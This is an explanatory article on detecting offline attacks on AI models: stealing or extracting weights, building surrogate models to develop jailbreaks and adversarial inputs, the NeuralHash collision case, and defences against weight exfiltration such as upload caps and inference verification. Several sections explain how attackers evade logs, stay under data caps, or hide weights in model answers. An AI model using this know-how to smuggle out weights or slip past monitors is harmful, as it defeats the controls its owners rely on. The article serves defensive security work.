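# Detecting attacks on AI models that are prepared offline on a copy

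## What it means to attack a model offline

In an offline attack on an AI model, the attacker develops the attack on a copy of the model, using their own machines and without contacting the target system. The target system's owner can log whatever reaches it, but not the work on the copy. Anyone who wants to detect the attack has to look at the steps around that work: how the attacker took the copy, whether they tried the attack on the real system, how they used it, and whether they later released a model built from the copy.

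Password security has the same problem in a simpler form. Someone guessing passwords at a login page sends every guess to the site, which can record the guesses and block the guesser. *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, part of the digital identity guidelines from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), requires a site to disable a password after at most 100 failed attempts in a row.

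A thief who has the site's password file faces no such limit. The file normally holds hashes, which are scrambled forms of the passwords. Nobody can unscramble a hash directly, but the thief can scramble a guess in the same way and see whether the results match. NIST's *How Do I Create a Good Password?*, an April 2025 guide for the general public, estimates that a modern PC can make 100 billion guesses a second. There are about 200 billion passwords of eight lowercase letters, so the thief can try all of them in roughly two seconds. At the login page, 100 guesses at a random password of that kind would succeed about one time in two billion. The guesses made against the file don't appear in the site's logs, however long the thief keeps guessing.

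MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, keeps a catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer networks under the name ATT&CK. Attackers usually crack passwords on their own systems, MITRE notes there, outside the target's network. The entry offers five ways of detecting the cracking. Three of them look for cracking software on a machine that the defender watches, which helps only against an attacker careless enough to work there. The other two infer the cracking from its results, such as a sudden valid login to an account whose password hash somebody had copied earlier. (A site can also plant decoy passwords in the file, so that a login with one of them gives the theft away.)

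### From passwords to models

When the target is a model, the login page corresponds to the *live system*, which is the model as its owner runs it, behind an interface whose traffic the owner can log. *Telemetry* is the records a system produces about its use (queries, accounts, file access, network traffic). The stolen file corresponds to a *copied model*, any model in the attacker's hands that reproduces the live one exactly or approximately. An approximate copy is a *surrogate*, which the attacker has trained or chosen to behave like the live model.

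The valuable part of a copy is its *weights*, the learned numbers that make up a model. An attacker who has them can run the model, alter it, and inspect its internal calculations as well as its answers, which is called *white-box access*. To find a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a language model to answer requests it would normally refuse, the attacker can use the weights to calculate which small changes to a prompt would make a compliant answer more probable, keep the best change, and repeat this thousands of times. An attacker without the weights has to send variants of the prompt to the live system and compare the answers, and each of those queries appears in the owner's log.

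If the attacker did this work on a surrogate, the finished prompt still has to work on the live model. An attack developed on one model that succeeds on another is said to *transfer*. The password comparison starts to fail here, because a thief who finds a matching hash knows that their first login will succeed, while an attacker who succeeds on a surrogate can only expect the prompt to work on the live model.

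Another difference favours the attacker. Sites can slow offline password guessing in advance, and NIST instructs them to do so by storing passwords with a hashing method designed to make each guess take more computation. Model owners have no equivalent defence, because the weights have to run quickly for customers and will run just as quickly for a thief with the same hardware.

### Three ways to get a copy

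The most direct way to get a copy is to steal the weights. An intruder or an insider copies the file off the owner's servers. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems that MITRE still updates, lists this as "Exfiltration via Cyber Means". The thief gets an exact copy of the model, but a live system often has other parts around the model, such as hidden instructions and filters on queries and answers, and a thief who took only the weights has none of them.

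In *extraction*, the attacker queries the live model and trains their own model, the surrogate, on its answers. This requires no break-in. Training one model on another's outputs is called *distillation*. It is lawful with the owner's permission, and it is also the usual method of extraction for language models. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the procedure. With a budget of B queries, the attacker assembles a dataset D = {(q₁, r₁), …, (q_B, r_B)}, where each q is a query and each r is the response to train on. The surrogate is then f_S = Train(D).

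That formula does not include the live model's weights. The surrogate has its own weights, often far fewer. In one of Liu and colleagues' set-ups, the live model has 70 billion weights and the surrogate has 8 billion. Most of their comparisons allow 1,000 queries, and the largest budget is 10,000.

Such a copy can be judged by its capability, meaning how well it does on tasks it did not train on, or by its fidelity, meaning how closely its behaviour matches the live model's. A copy that solved as many mathematics problems as the original but failed on quite different ones would have high capability and middling fidelity. When Liu and colleagues compared six extraction attacks, the ranking depended on the metric.

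"Extraction" can also have a broader meaning. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025) uses "model extraction" for any attack that seeks information about the model. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) treats recovering a model's parameters or architecture as a separate type of extraction from copying its general abilities or one targeted ability. Readers should check which meaning applies when someone is said to have "extracted" a model, because an attacker with a working imitation has much less than one with the weights.

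The third way is to obtain the model lawfully. Developers publish the weights of many models for anyone to download, and others ship models inside phone apps or devices. MITRE describes attackers who search public sources for file formats used to store models, and app stores for apps with AI components. An owner who hosts the file may learn who downloaded it, but a download is not evidence of bad intent.

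How closely this kind of copy matches the live model depends on what the owner runs. If the live system uses the published model unchanged, the download is as exact as a stolen file. But MITRE points out that organisations commonly take an open-source architecture and train it further on their own data, in which case the attacker's copy may resemble the live model closely or only loosely. A model taken from a device is identical to the one on every other device with the same version, though the owner may run a larger model on its servers.

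### What the attacker does with it

An attacker can use a copy of a model to prepare an attack on the live system. They search on their own machines for a jailbreak, or for an image that a classifier will misclassify, and send only the finished attack to the live system. Fidelity to the live model matters most for this use, because the attack has to work on that model.

The other use is to do harm with the copy itself. An attacker who has the weights can train away the model's refusals and run it for purposes the owner would have blocked. They can also sell it, or release a derived model under another name. The copy must be capable, but its fidelity to the original hardly matters, because a surrogate can write working malware without writing it in the original's words. Once the attacker has the copy, monitoring queries to the live system cannot detect this use, because the live system is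 not involved.

### Attack staging and proxy models

ATLAS places most of the preparatory work under "AI Attack Staging", the phase in which adversaries use their knowledge of and access to a target to tailor an attack. MITRE's examples include training proxy models, poisoning the target model (corrupting it so that it misbehaves) and crafting adversarial data (inputs altered to produce the effect the attacker wants). Attackers can perform some of these techniques offline, and those "are thus difficult to mitigate". Poisoning a live model, however, requires access to the model or to the data its owner trains it on.

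"Proxy model" is ATLAS's term for what is here a surrogate. The purpose of creating one, in MITRE's description, is to simulate complete access to the target "in a fully offline manner", and an attacker can go about it in several ways:

- They can train the proxy from materials that resemble the target's: similar data, the same architecture, a related pre-trained model. This also lets them check an existing attack without touching the target.
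- They can replicate the target by querying it repeatedly and using its answers as training labels, which is extraction. The collection happens on the live system and the training happens offline.
- They can take an off-the-shelf pre-trained model and use it as it is.

Only replication requires queries to the live model, so even careful query monitoring gives the owner nothing to examine if the attacker uses either of the other two variants. However, the attacker's copy will probably match the live model less closely.

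The attacker then optimises the attack on one or more proxies, to which they have full access, and relies on it transferring to the target. MITRE writes that the attack should transfer if the proxies are close enough to the target, but its catalogue gives no success rate. An attacker who wants more assurance can verify the attack through the live interface or on an offline copy. MITRE warns that this step may also be hard to detect, since a minimal number of queries can be enough.

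MITRE also grades each technique by maturity. Theft by cyber means and extraction both have the top grade, "realized", for techniques attackers have used in real incidents. Creating a proxy model, gaining full white-box access and verifying an attack have the middle grade, "demonstrated". These grades are only weak evidence that attackers who obtain copies seldom stage attacks on them. A technique reaches the top grade only when somebody has observed it in use, and offline work is the part of an attack that defenders are least able to observe.

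### Why a good detector can still give mostly false alarms

Where a step does leave telemetry, the owner can run a detector on it. The *detection rate* is the share of real attacks that trigger an alarm, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless cases that do. How far the owner can trust an alarm depends on both rates and on the *base rate*, which is how common attacks are among everything the detector examines.

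Suppose a service has 100,000 accounts and 10 of them are extracting the model, a base rate of 1 in 10,000. The owner runs a detector with a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. It flags 9 of the 10 attackers and about 1,000 of the 99,990 harmless accounts, so fewer than 1% of the roughly 1,009 flagged accounts are attackers.

In general, with detection rate d, false-alarm rate f and base rate b, the share of alarms that are real is

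db / (db + f(1 − b)).

When b is very small, the usefulness of the alarms depends almost entirely on the false-alarm rate, f. In the example, a perfect detection rate would add only one real alarm. Cutting f from 1% to 0.01% would leave about 10 false alarms beside the 9 real ones, few enough for a small team to investigate them all.

Researchers can measure d and f by experiment. Liu and colleagues, for instance, calibrate query detectors on batches of harmless queries, then test them on new batches, some harmless and some from extraction attacks. The base rate has to come from the service itself, and an owner who has never caught an extraction campaign can only guess at it.

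All of these figures also cover only what the detector examines. An attacker who has downloaded a published relative of the model and is working on it offline, but has not yet opened an account, is not among the 10 in the example. The owner could measure a detection rate of 100% and still know nothing about this attacker.

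## Why work on a copy leaves no record, and which steps do

Someone who already has a copy of a model could spend the next month developing an attack on it or leave it alone. If nothing they do reaches the owner's systems, the owner logs the same kinds of customers, queries and file transfers either way. No improvement to the detector would reveal the attacker, because there is no difference to detect.

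The two logs need not be identical, since traffic varies by chance from month to month. What matches is the probability of each possible log. Write L for the log the owner collects over the month. Then for every possible log ℓ,

P(L = ℓ | work on the copy) = P(L = ℓ | no work).

A detector is a rule for turning a log into an alarm or no alarm. Let a(ℓ) be the probability that it raises an alarm on log ℓ. Its detection rate d and false-alarm rate f are

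d = Σ a(ℓ) · P(L = ℓ | work on the copy)

f = Σ a(ℓ) · P(L = ℓ | no work)

where each sum runs over all possible logs. The two sums are equal term by term, so d = f. A detector that raises an alarm in 5% of months without an attack also raises one in 5% of the months in which somebody is working on a copy. The owner can make it more sensitive, but false alarms rise by exactly as much. If d = f, the formula for the share of alarms that are real reduces to b, the base rate, so an alarm tells the owner nothing they didn't already believe.

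This holds for any rule at all, including one that uses unlimited computing power and a perfect knowledge of normal traffic. (An attacker who does send queries, but makes them resemble an ordinary customer's, gets a weaker form of the same protection.)

### What the argument assumes

The argument depends on the attacker having no further contact with the owner, but attackers often have reasons to make contact. Someone working on a surrogate may want to test on the live system whether the attack transfers, and MITRE adds that they can feed the result back into their training. If the surrogate is a poor imitation, they may need another round of queries. An attacker who runs the owner's whole application, rather than the bare weights, has to stop it from contacting the owner for updates or licence checks.

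Strictly, work on a copy leaves no record with the owner only if it doesn't change the attacker's contact with them. If a paying customer steals the model and then cancels the subscription, the owner's log changes because the customer's requests stop. That change is only slight evidence of an attack, because customers leave every day for other reasons.

Months with and without offline work can also differ for a reason unrelated to the attacker's behaviour. If people tend to start work on copies just after a new model comes out, when traffic is also unusual, a detector that responds to unusual traffic will fire more often in months with offline work. Its alerts then indicate months when attacks are more common, which the owner could have learned from the release calendar, but they don't identify an attacker.

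The argument covers only the owner's logs, and other people may have records of the work. MITRE notes that developing attacks often takes expensive computing, and that attackers may use free services such as Google Colaboratory or rent machines from a large cloud company, sometimes spreading the work over several workspaces to avoid detection. The cloud company then has records of the account, the payment and the machine hours used. But these look much like the records of any other customer doing machine learning, and the company normally has no reason to connect them with a particular model's owner. An attacker who buys ordinary consumer hardware avoids leaving these cloud records, and MITRE warns that such devices can be hard to trace.

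### Five steps and their records

The table divides an offline attack into five steps. An attacker can skip the third, and many attacks end with the fourth.

| Step | Who could hold a record | Which record | How long before the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting the copy | The owner, for theft or extraction; a model repository or other host, for a download; usually nobody, for a model taken from a device | File access and outgoing traffic; queries and accounts; registrations and downloads | As long as the attacker cares to wait, possibly years |
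| Developing the attack | A cloud or hosting firm, if the attacker rents machines; otherwise nobody | Account, payment, machine hours | Usually hours to months, but the holder has no reason to look |
| Checking it | The owner, if the attacker checks on the live system; nobody, if they check on an exact copy | A few queries, perhaps only one | Minutes, or as long as the attacker waits |
| Using it | The owner, if the live system is the target; the victim; only the victim, if the attacker does harm with the copy itself | The input that carries the attack, and the response; the damage | None: the record appears with the harm |
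| What follows | A model repository, if the attacker releases a derived model; the owner or anyone else who examines that model; victims | The upload; fingerprints in the model; complaints | After the first harm, though perhaps before later harm |

The intervals are estimates of what is possible, because attackers who were never caught have left no timings to measure.

In *Microsoft Azure Service Disruption*, a case study in MITRE's catalogue, a red team (people who attack a system with its owner's permission) had the target model and its data, and used them offline to craft inputs that the model would get wrong. The team then submitted those inputs to the production system through an exposed interface to check that they worked, and submitted them again to carry out the attack. The production system could have logged the check and the attack, but not the offline search that produced the inputs.

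Only two steps can warn the owner before the harm, getting the copy and checking the attack, and the attacker has some control over both. An attacker who downloads the exact model in use and checks the attack on that copy sends the owner nothing until the attack itself. Even the attack may not reach the owner's systems. MITRE points out that an attacker can verify an attack once and then use it against many devices that each run their own copy of the model. In that case, the device owners are the ones who might notice.

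Some downloads are less anonymous. MITRE notes that some hosts ask for a name and email address, a cloud account key or a written request before they release a file. These details help mainly after an attack, when investigators already have a suspect to check against them.

How long an owner keeps logs also matters, because the harm comes long after the first step. A large transfer that looked routine in March may become important in November, when an attack appears that somebody could only have built with the weights. If the owner deletes transfer records after 90 days, the record of that transfer will be gone.

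### The NeuralHash case

In August 2021 a group of strangers publicly carried out most of these steps on NeuralHash, a model that Apple had put on its customers' devices. NeuralHash was part of a planned system for finding child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in photographs uploaded to Apple's iCloud storage service. Apple announced the plan on 5 August, and *Apple says new feature to find child abuse images doesn't create a backdoor* (Gurman, 2021) reported on a briefing held the next day.

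NeuralHash is a perceptual hash, which is meant to stay the same when someone resizes or recompresses a picture. A password hash, by contrast, changes completely if one letter of the password changes. NeuralHash uses a neural network to turn the picture into 128 numbers, then uses a fixed table of numbers to turn those into 96. The sign of each of the 96 gives one bit of the hash. Two pictures with the same 96 bits count as the same picture, and if they are different, they form a collision.

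Apple (2021) described the rest of the system in a security review that month. The phone would compare each upload's hash with an encrypted list of hashes of known abuse images. The encryption would hide the result from the phone, and from Apple's servers until an account exceeded a threshold of matches, initially 30. Apple could then see low-resolution versions of the matching pictures. Its server would check those with a second, independent perceptual hash and send any that matched again to human reviewers.

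Apple's hashing model had to run on the phone, so it had to be stored there. Educated Guesswork, a blog on internet security, explains that services that hash pictures on their own servers can keep the algorithm secret. Apple's design gave up that secrecy, partly because Apple wanted outside researchers to be able to inspect the code.

A developer calling themselves Asuhariet Ygvar found the model already in Apple's operating systems. According to GitHub, a site for sharing code, the project was created on 15 August, and Ygvar drew attention to it on 18 August. The instructions in *AppleNeuralHash2ONNX* (AsuharietYgvar, 2021) list four files to copy. These were in a system folder on any recent Mac, and anyone without a Mac could unpack them from an iOS installation file on a Linux machine. A few commands then converted the model to a standard format that ordinary computers can run.

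The converted model had Apple's own weights, but its hashes could differ slightly from those computed on Apple's devices. Small rounding differences accumulate over the network's more than 200 layers, so the hash can vary with the hardware. On Ygvar's sample picture, the copy's hash differed from a recent Mac's in 2 of the 96 bits and from an iPad Pro's in 7. An attacker who needed an exact match would want to test for it on the right kind of device, but could buy one and run the test at home.

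The first collision came within hours. Vice's *Apple Defends Its Anti-Child Abuse Imagery Tech After Claims of Hash Collisions* reported both events, and Educated Guesswork's *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?* credits the collision to Cory Cornelius. Lightrun's *Working Collision?* reproduces the message announcing it, which shows two commands run on the extracted model. One hashes a file named after a beagle, the other hashes a file named "collision", and both produce the same hash.

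Later that year, Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues showed in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (2021) that anyone with the model could make collisions in bulk. They took the model from a Mac and used the hashes of 20,580 dog photographs in place of Apple's secret list. For each of 10,000 other pictures, they picked the nearest dog-photograph hash as the target. They then used the model's internal calculations to find small pixel changes that would bring the picture's hash closer to the target, applied them, and repeated. A penalty in the calculation discouraged visible changes.

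The attack succeeded on 90.81% of the pictures, after 1,190 steps on average, and stopped at 10,000 steps on the others, for a total of about 20 million steps. Sending each attempt to a live service would have taken millions of queries, and probably more without white-box access. The network has only 1.8 million weights, so a single ordinary computer can run it. Comparable work on a language model with tens of billions of weights takes far more hardware, which the attacker is more likely to rent, leaving a record with a cloud company.

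Apple replied the same day, 18 August. It told Vice that the version on GitHub was a generic one, not the final version for iCloud, and that the algorithm was never supposed to be secret. It also said that a second algorithm, whose workings it kept secret, would run on its servers and check any account past the threshold. According to Educated Guesswork, Apple had left this second check out of its original announcement but disclosed its existence the week before the collision.

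Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, told Vice that he expected the version Apple eventually activated to have collisions too, unless Apple changed the function first. That seems right for NeuralHash itself, but a collision might not also have passed the hidden check. According to Educated Guesswork, that depended on how independent the two hashes were, and the second probably had a similar structure to the first.

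### What Apple could have logged

Apple had almost no chance of noticing anyone copy the model. It shipped the model only as part of iOS and macOS, so at most it could have logged who downloaded or installed those systems, which is nearly all its customers. People worked on the collisions on their own machines, so Apple had no record of that work and learned of the collisions when everyone else did.

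Checking is less simple, because the attacker could have two purposes. One is forgery, which means giving an innocent picture the hash of a known abuse image, then getting the picture into a victim's photo library so that the system flags the victim. The forger needs a hash that is really on Apple's list. Apple encrypted the list, and the collisions of August 2021 did not involve it. Someone who possessed a known abuse image could compute its hash, but could only guess that it was listed, because Apple designed the system so that the phone would not reveal this. To find out, they would have had to upload more than 30 forgeries and see what happened to the account, and Apple could have logged those uploads.

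Apple could also have logged the forgery when it was used. Once the victim's account exceeded the threshold, Apple's servers would have decrypted the matches, run the second check and, if the pictures passed it, sent them to reviewers.

The other purpose is evasion, which means altering an abuse image until its hash no longer matches. The second check doesn't help here, because a picture that doesn't match never reaches it. Apple's servers would have received the altered picture as an encrypted upload that looked like any other. So using the attack, like preparing it offline, would have left no useful record, even though the attacker was in contact with Apple throughout.

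Evasion didn't always require a copy of the model. Struppek and colleagues found that mirroring a picture changed 29% of the bits in its hash, and anyone with a photo editor can mirror a picture. With a copy, an attacker could evade the match using changes that are hard to see. Educated Guesswork noted that people could also avoid the scan by turning off iCloud Photos.

Apple never tested its server checks in live use. By 3 September 2021 it had delayed the launch after widespread criticism, and in December 2022 it told *Wired* that it had abandoned the plan, as TidBITS's *Apple Explains Pullback from CSAM Photo-Scanning* (2023) recounts.

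### What a log without alerts proves

Most owners never get a public announcement on GitHub. They have a log with no alarms and must decide how much it should reassure them.

Let p be the owner's estimate, before looking at the log, that somebody has taken a copy. Let d be the chance that the monitoring would have fired if somebody had, and f the chance of a false alarm over the same period if nobody had. After a period without alarms, the estimate becomes

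p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)).

Suppose p is 20%, d is 30% and f is 1%. The numerator is 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, and the denominator is 0.14 + 0.8 × 0.99 = 0.932. The new estimate is 0.14 / 0.932, or about 15%, down only slightly from 20%. An alarm from the same monitoring would have raised the estimate to 88%, so an alarm is much stronger evidence for this owner than the lack of one.

A lack of alerts would lower the estimate to 5% if the monitoring had a 79% chance of flagging a real case, and to 1% if that chance were 96%.

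If the monitoring covers none of the steps the attacker took, d equals f and the factors (1 − d) and (1 − f) cancel, so the estimate stays at 20% however well the monitoring catches other things.

Waiting longer doesn't necessarily help. If the 30% is the chance that a theft sets off an alarm when it happens, another year without an alarm provides no more evidence about a theft that may have taken place last spring. A second detector can help. If it also has a 30% chance of firing and a 1% false-alarm rate, and its misses are unrelated to those of the first, the absence of an alarm from both lowers the estimate to about 11%. If it misses the same thefts as the first, the absence of a second alarm barely changes the estimate.

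The 30% can mislead because it is usually an average over several ways of getting the copy. Suppose the 20% consists of a 10% chance that someone stole the weights from the owner's servers and a 10% chance that someone took the same model from a device. The monitoring has a 60% chance of firing on the server theft, but only a 1% chance of firing on the device copy, the same as when no copy was taken. After a period with no alarms, the chance of a server theft has fallen from 10% to about 4%, while the chance of a device copy has risen to nearly 11%. The total is still about 15%, and most of it now comes from device copies, which the owner's monitoring doesn't cover.

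## Detecting theft of the model file

To steal a private model's weights, someone has to read the stored file and move it off machines the owner runs, and both actions can leave records. Since a thief with an exact copy can prepare and test an attack offline, the theft is often the owner's last chance to notice the copy before someone uses it.

Owners who publish their weights or ship the model on devices, as Apple did with NeuralHash, can't detect an attacker by watching for copying, because copying the file is part of ordinary use. An owner who wants to keep the weights private can start with the list of people and programs that are allowed to read them.

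### Who may read the weights, and who did

Most legitimate access to the model file comes from programs. A server loads the weights each time it starts, and jobs that train or test the model read them too. People rarely need to open the file, so the owner can check each case by hand when someone does.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes access controls that make these checks easier. An employee who needs the weights has to log in with a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. Every legitimate read by a person should therefore have a matching request, and a read without one deserves attention whatever its size or timing. Some unmatched reads will still be harmless, such as those by an engineer using an emergency account during an outage or by a job set up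 with the wrong permissions.

Access records are much less effective at detecting theft by people authorized to access the model file. An approved employee with a plausible reason for access produces the same entries whether or not they later steal it. Anthropic's standard covers employees who have no access to the systems that process the weights, but excludes those who have or can request it. The second approval does make a single stolen account less useful.

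The owner may also depend on other companies' records. Anthropic requires partners that host its models to have equivalent controls, including audit logs, but an intruder at a partner would appear first in the partner's logs.

### Unusual reads and new copies

A detailed log also records which machine read the file, when, and how much of it. A server that runs the model normally reads the whole file once and keeps it in memory. It would be odd for a machine that never runs the model to read the file, or for a new file of about the same size to appear in somebody's personal storage.

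Theft is hard to detect because owners often copy their own weights. Training jobs save intermediate versions, engineers convert the model to more compact number formats, and a launch sends copies to many new servers at once. If servers load the weights 2,000 times a day and a detector wrongly flags 0.1% of those reads, it will raise about 730 false alarms a year, even though there may be no thefts. A detector trained on activity from quiet weeks will do worse during a launch.

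The owner can also scan storage for copies of the weights by searching for files with the same checksum, a short code calculated from a file's contents. This search misses copies that the thief has compressed, encrypted or split, because each of these changes the checksum.

Decoys produce fewer false alarms. Anthropic lists honeypots, which are systems or files set out as bait, among its monitoring measures. A fake weights file works like a decoy password, since nobody has a good reason to use either. Backup software and security scanners open everything, so the owner has to exclude them from the alerts. A thief who knows where the real file is can avoid the decoy.

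All of these records can miss an intruder who has taken over a server that runs the model. The server has already loaded the weights for a legitimate reason, so the intruder can copy them from memory without opening the file again.

### How much data leaves

Karvonen (2024), in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, points out that stolen weights must leave the data centre either physically, for instance on a hard drive, or through its internet connection. Network records don't show the removal of a hard drive. If the weights leave over the internet, their very large size is an advantage to the owner.

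Take a model with one trillion parameters (another word for its weights), each stored in one byte. The file is 1 terabyte (TB), or 8 × 10¹² bits. A connection that carries 1 gigabit a second can send it in

8 × 10¹² / 10⁹ = 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours.

A patient thief could instead spread the transfer over 90 days, which is 7,776,000 seconds. The speed they would need is

10¹² / 7,776,000 ≈ 129,000 bytes a second.

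That is 129 kilobytes a second, comparable to a single video call and about a thousandth of the speed of the fast copy.

An alarm on outbound transfer speed should catch a fast copy of the weights, but it will also fire on legitimate transfers. When the owner sends the model to a new data centre, a full set of weights leaves at high speed, just as in a theft, and only the destination and the paperwork differ. Normal outbound traffic also includes answers to customers, backups to another site, and logs. To catch a slow copy, the owner would have to set the alarm's threshold a thousand times lower, and almost any backup or software download would then trigger it.

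A cumulative limit doesn't have this problem. Ryan Greenblatt proposed one in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024), arguing that a cap on total uploads might protect the weights even if an attacker had full control of the servers. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes (GB) leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB, whatever method they used. The slow copy above sends about 11 GB a day, so a cap of 10 GB per quarter would stop it within the first day, with 99% of the file still inside. The cap also doesn't require anyone to decide whether a particular transfer looks suspicious.

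The period a data cap covers matters as much as the amount it allows. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* gives the example of a 100 GB daily cap on the only wire to a processor, which would stretch the theft of a 1 TB file to at least ten days. The 90-day copy would easily stay under that cap. Because a daily cap limits only speed, the owner also needs a cap on the total data sent from all machines for as long as the model is worth stealing. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, describe an attacker who takes one ten-thousandth of the weights from each of 10,000 servers, which for a 1 TB model is only 100 MB per server.

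The owner should not set the cap on outgoing data by the size of the file on disk, because a thief could compress the weights before sending them. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) estimates that compression could shrink weights 16 to 100 times, which would reduce a trillion parameters stored in two bytes each from 2 TB to between 20 and 125 GB.

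How low the cap can be set depends on how much other data the machines have to send. A research cluster may need to send out very little, but a live system has to send answers to customers, who stop getting them once the allowance runs out. A reply defending the idea in the comments on *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* calls it a core assumption that a company's normal outflow is of a similar scale to its weights. For a service with a 1 TB model that sends out 1 TB of answers a day, this is true over one day, but over 90 days the service sends out 90 times the size of the model.

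Text generally compresses much better than weights do, so the owner can set a lower cap by compressing answers before they leave. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* also suggests a stricter arrangement, in which the most capable model sends only brief replies to a weaker model's questions, and the weaker model writes the full text for the customer.

### Data hidden in the model's answers

With a cap in place, an intruder on a live system may try to hide the weights in the model's answers and send them out a little at a time. A commenter on Greenblatt's post calculated that hiding 128 bytes in each user session would leak a 0.64 TB model in 550 months at 10 million sessions a month, or in 5.5 months at a billion sessions a month.

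Karvonen proposed having a language model measure how surprising each outgoing text is. Rinberg and colleagues note that this would catch weights sent as obvious gibberish, but that a careful attacker can hide data in text that reads naturally. Their method, *inference verification*, instead checks whether the model would have written the answer.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the server picks one at random. The random choices come from a seed, a number that a computer uses to generate a long series of apparently random numbers. Anyone with the prompt, the weights and the seed can repeat the process and should get the same answer. An intruder who hides data in an answer by choosing different tokens will cause mismatches between that answer and the repeated one.

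In the proposed design, the owner logs every prompt, answer and seed. A separate, trusted server then re-runs a random sample of the requests and compares the resulting tokens with those in the log. Checking an answer takes less computation than generating it, because the server already has the finished text and can process all its tokens at once.

Harmless answers cause mismatches too. Rounding differences between machines, like those that changed some bits of NeuralHash's hashes, can tip the choice between two tokens that were nearly tied. The verifier therefore estimates how likely each token is under normal rounding and accepts any that are likely enough. If Aₜ is the set of tokens it would accept at position t, an attacker who wants to avoid a flag can hide at most

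Σ log₂ |Aₜ| bits

in the answer, where the sum runs over all positions. A position with one acceptable token can carry log₂ 1 = 0 bits, and a position with two can carry one bit. In the experiments only about 2% of tokens were at positions where rounding left the choice open. If each of those offers two options, a 500-token answer can hide about 10 bits. The bound holds for any way of hiding the data, so the owner doesn't have to guess which one the attacker will use.

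Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on four openly available models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. For the largest, they report that it cut the information an attacker could send to less than 0.5%, which makes a theft at least 200 times slower. For a 1 TB model on a service with 1,000 GB of traffic a day, the minimum time to steal the model rises from about one day to more than 200. That calculation assumes the weights can't be compressed. A thief who first shrank the file eightfold would need 25 days.

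The delay helps only if something else can catch the intruder in the meantime. Brown and colleagues model this with a fixed chance p of discovery each day, so the intruder stays undiscovered for T days with probability (1 − p)ᵀ. If p is 1%, that probability is 78% over 25 days and 13% over 200. Assuming a fixed p is optimistic, because an intruder who does very little each day may also be harder to find.

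The sample size the owner needs depends on the share of answers that carry hidden data. If it is 1%, a random sample of about 460 answers has a 99% chance of including at least one. A sample of 12,460 has the same chance of including at least 100. The owner must still recognise these answers in the sample, which depends on the false-alarm rate.

Rinberg and colleagues give two figures for the share of harmless tokens that raise a flag, 10⁻² (1%) in the abstract and 10⁻²% (0.01%) in the list of contributions. If flags are independent of each other, 99% of harmless 500-token answers will contain at least one flagged token at the first rate, and about 5% will at the second. At either rate, the owner needs a rule for combining flags across many answers, which Rinberg and colleagues leave to whoever runs the system.

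### Combining evidence from many answers

Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) give such a rule in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*. They found that between 41% and 87% of harmless answers, depending on the model, contained at least one mismatch. They also tested an alarm that goes off at the first token in the earlier method's most serious category. It went off on 98% to 100% of harmless streams of 250 answers and missed every stream from an attacker who didn't know the seed.

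Their monitor keeps a running score that starts at 1. After each answer it multiplies the score by

E = 1 + λ(A − q).

Here A is 1 if the answer contains a mismatch that rounding doesn't easily explain, and 0 otherwise. The number q is a cautious upper estimate of how often harmless answers contain one. The monitor chooses λ, which sets how far the score can move, before it checks the answer. In harmless traffic A averages no more than q, so E averages no more than 1, and the score has no tendency to grow. A theorem in probability theory then limits the chance that the score *ever* reaches 200 to 1 in 200, however long the monitor runs. Allowing another 0.5% for a bad estimate of q gives a total false-alarm probability of at most 1%. (The full version averages seven such scores, each with a different standard for what counts as a suspicious mismatch.)

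The monitor caught the attacker without the seed in every stream, typically after 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms. An attacker who knows the seed can confine the changes to places where rounding could plausibly explain them. Against this attacker, the monitor caught every stream that leaked 0.026 bits per token with a 32-billion-parameter model, but none with a 30-billion-parameter model, even at 0.030 bits per token. The 30-billion-parameter model produces more unexplained mismatches in normal use, which makes the attacker's changes harder to detect.

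At 0.030 bits per token, leaking a model file is slow. A service that sends out 1 TB of text a day, at roughly four bytes per token, would leak about 1 GB a day if every answer carried hidden data. At that rate, a 1 TB file would take nearly three years to leak, and a 125 GB compressed file about four months. A password or an encryption key would leak almost immediately.

The 1,000 streams were resampled from a fairly small set of answers, so the absence of false alarms is weaker evidence than it would be with 1,000 independent streams. The 1% guarantee also holds only while live traffic resembles the traffic used for calibration. If a software update or a new kind of customer changes the traffic too much, the owner has to calibrate again.

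Verification works only if the intruder controls neither the log nor the verifying server and cannot predict which answers the server will check. It also can detect only weights smuggled out in the model's answers, so it misses someone who copies them from a backup.

### Which attackers the controls are meant to stop

Much of this work refers to a 2024 study in which RAND, a US research organisation, examined what it would take to protect weights from different kinds of attacker. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security firm Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the study, counts 38 distinct attack vectors. The study estimates how feasible each would be for attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-funded states.

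It also defines five security levels by the attackers a system should stop. A level 1 system can probably stop amateurs, a level 2 system most opportunistic attacks by professionals, and a level 3 system cybercrime syndicates and insiders. A level 4 system should stop most standard operations by the leading cyber-capable institutions, and a level 5 system should stop most top-priority operations by the most capable of them. The levels don't include detection rates. Rinberg and colleagues present inference verification mainly as a step from level 3 to level 4.

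Anthropic's 2025 report describes more than 100 new controls the company has installed, including central logging of security events, automated alerts, and limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. The controls are meant to protect against attackers such as criminal groups, corporate spies and state-sponsored groups that don't single out Anthropic. State programmes that specifically target the company are out of scope.

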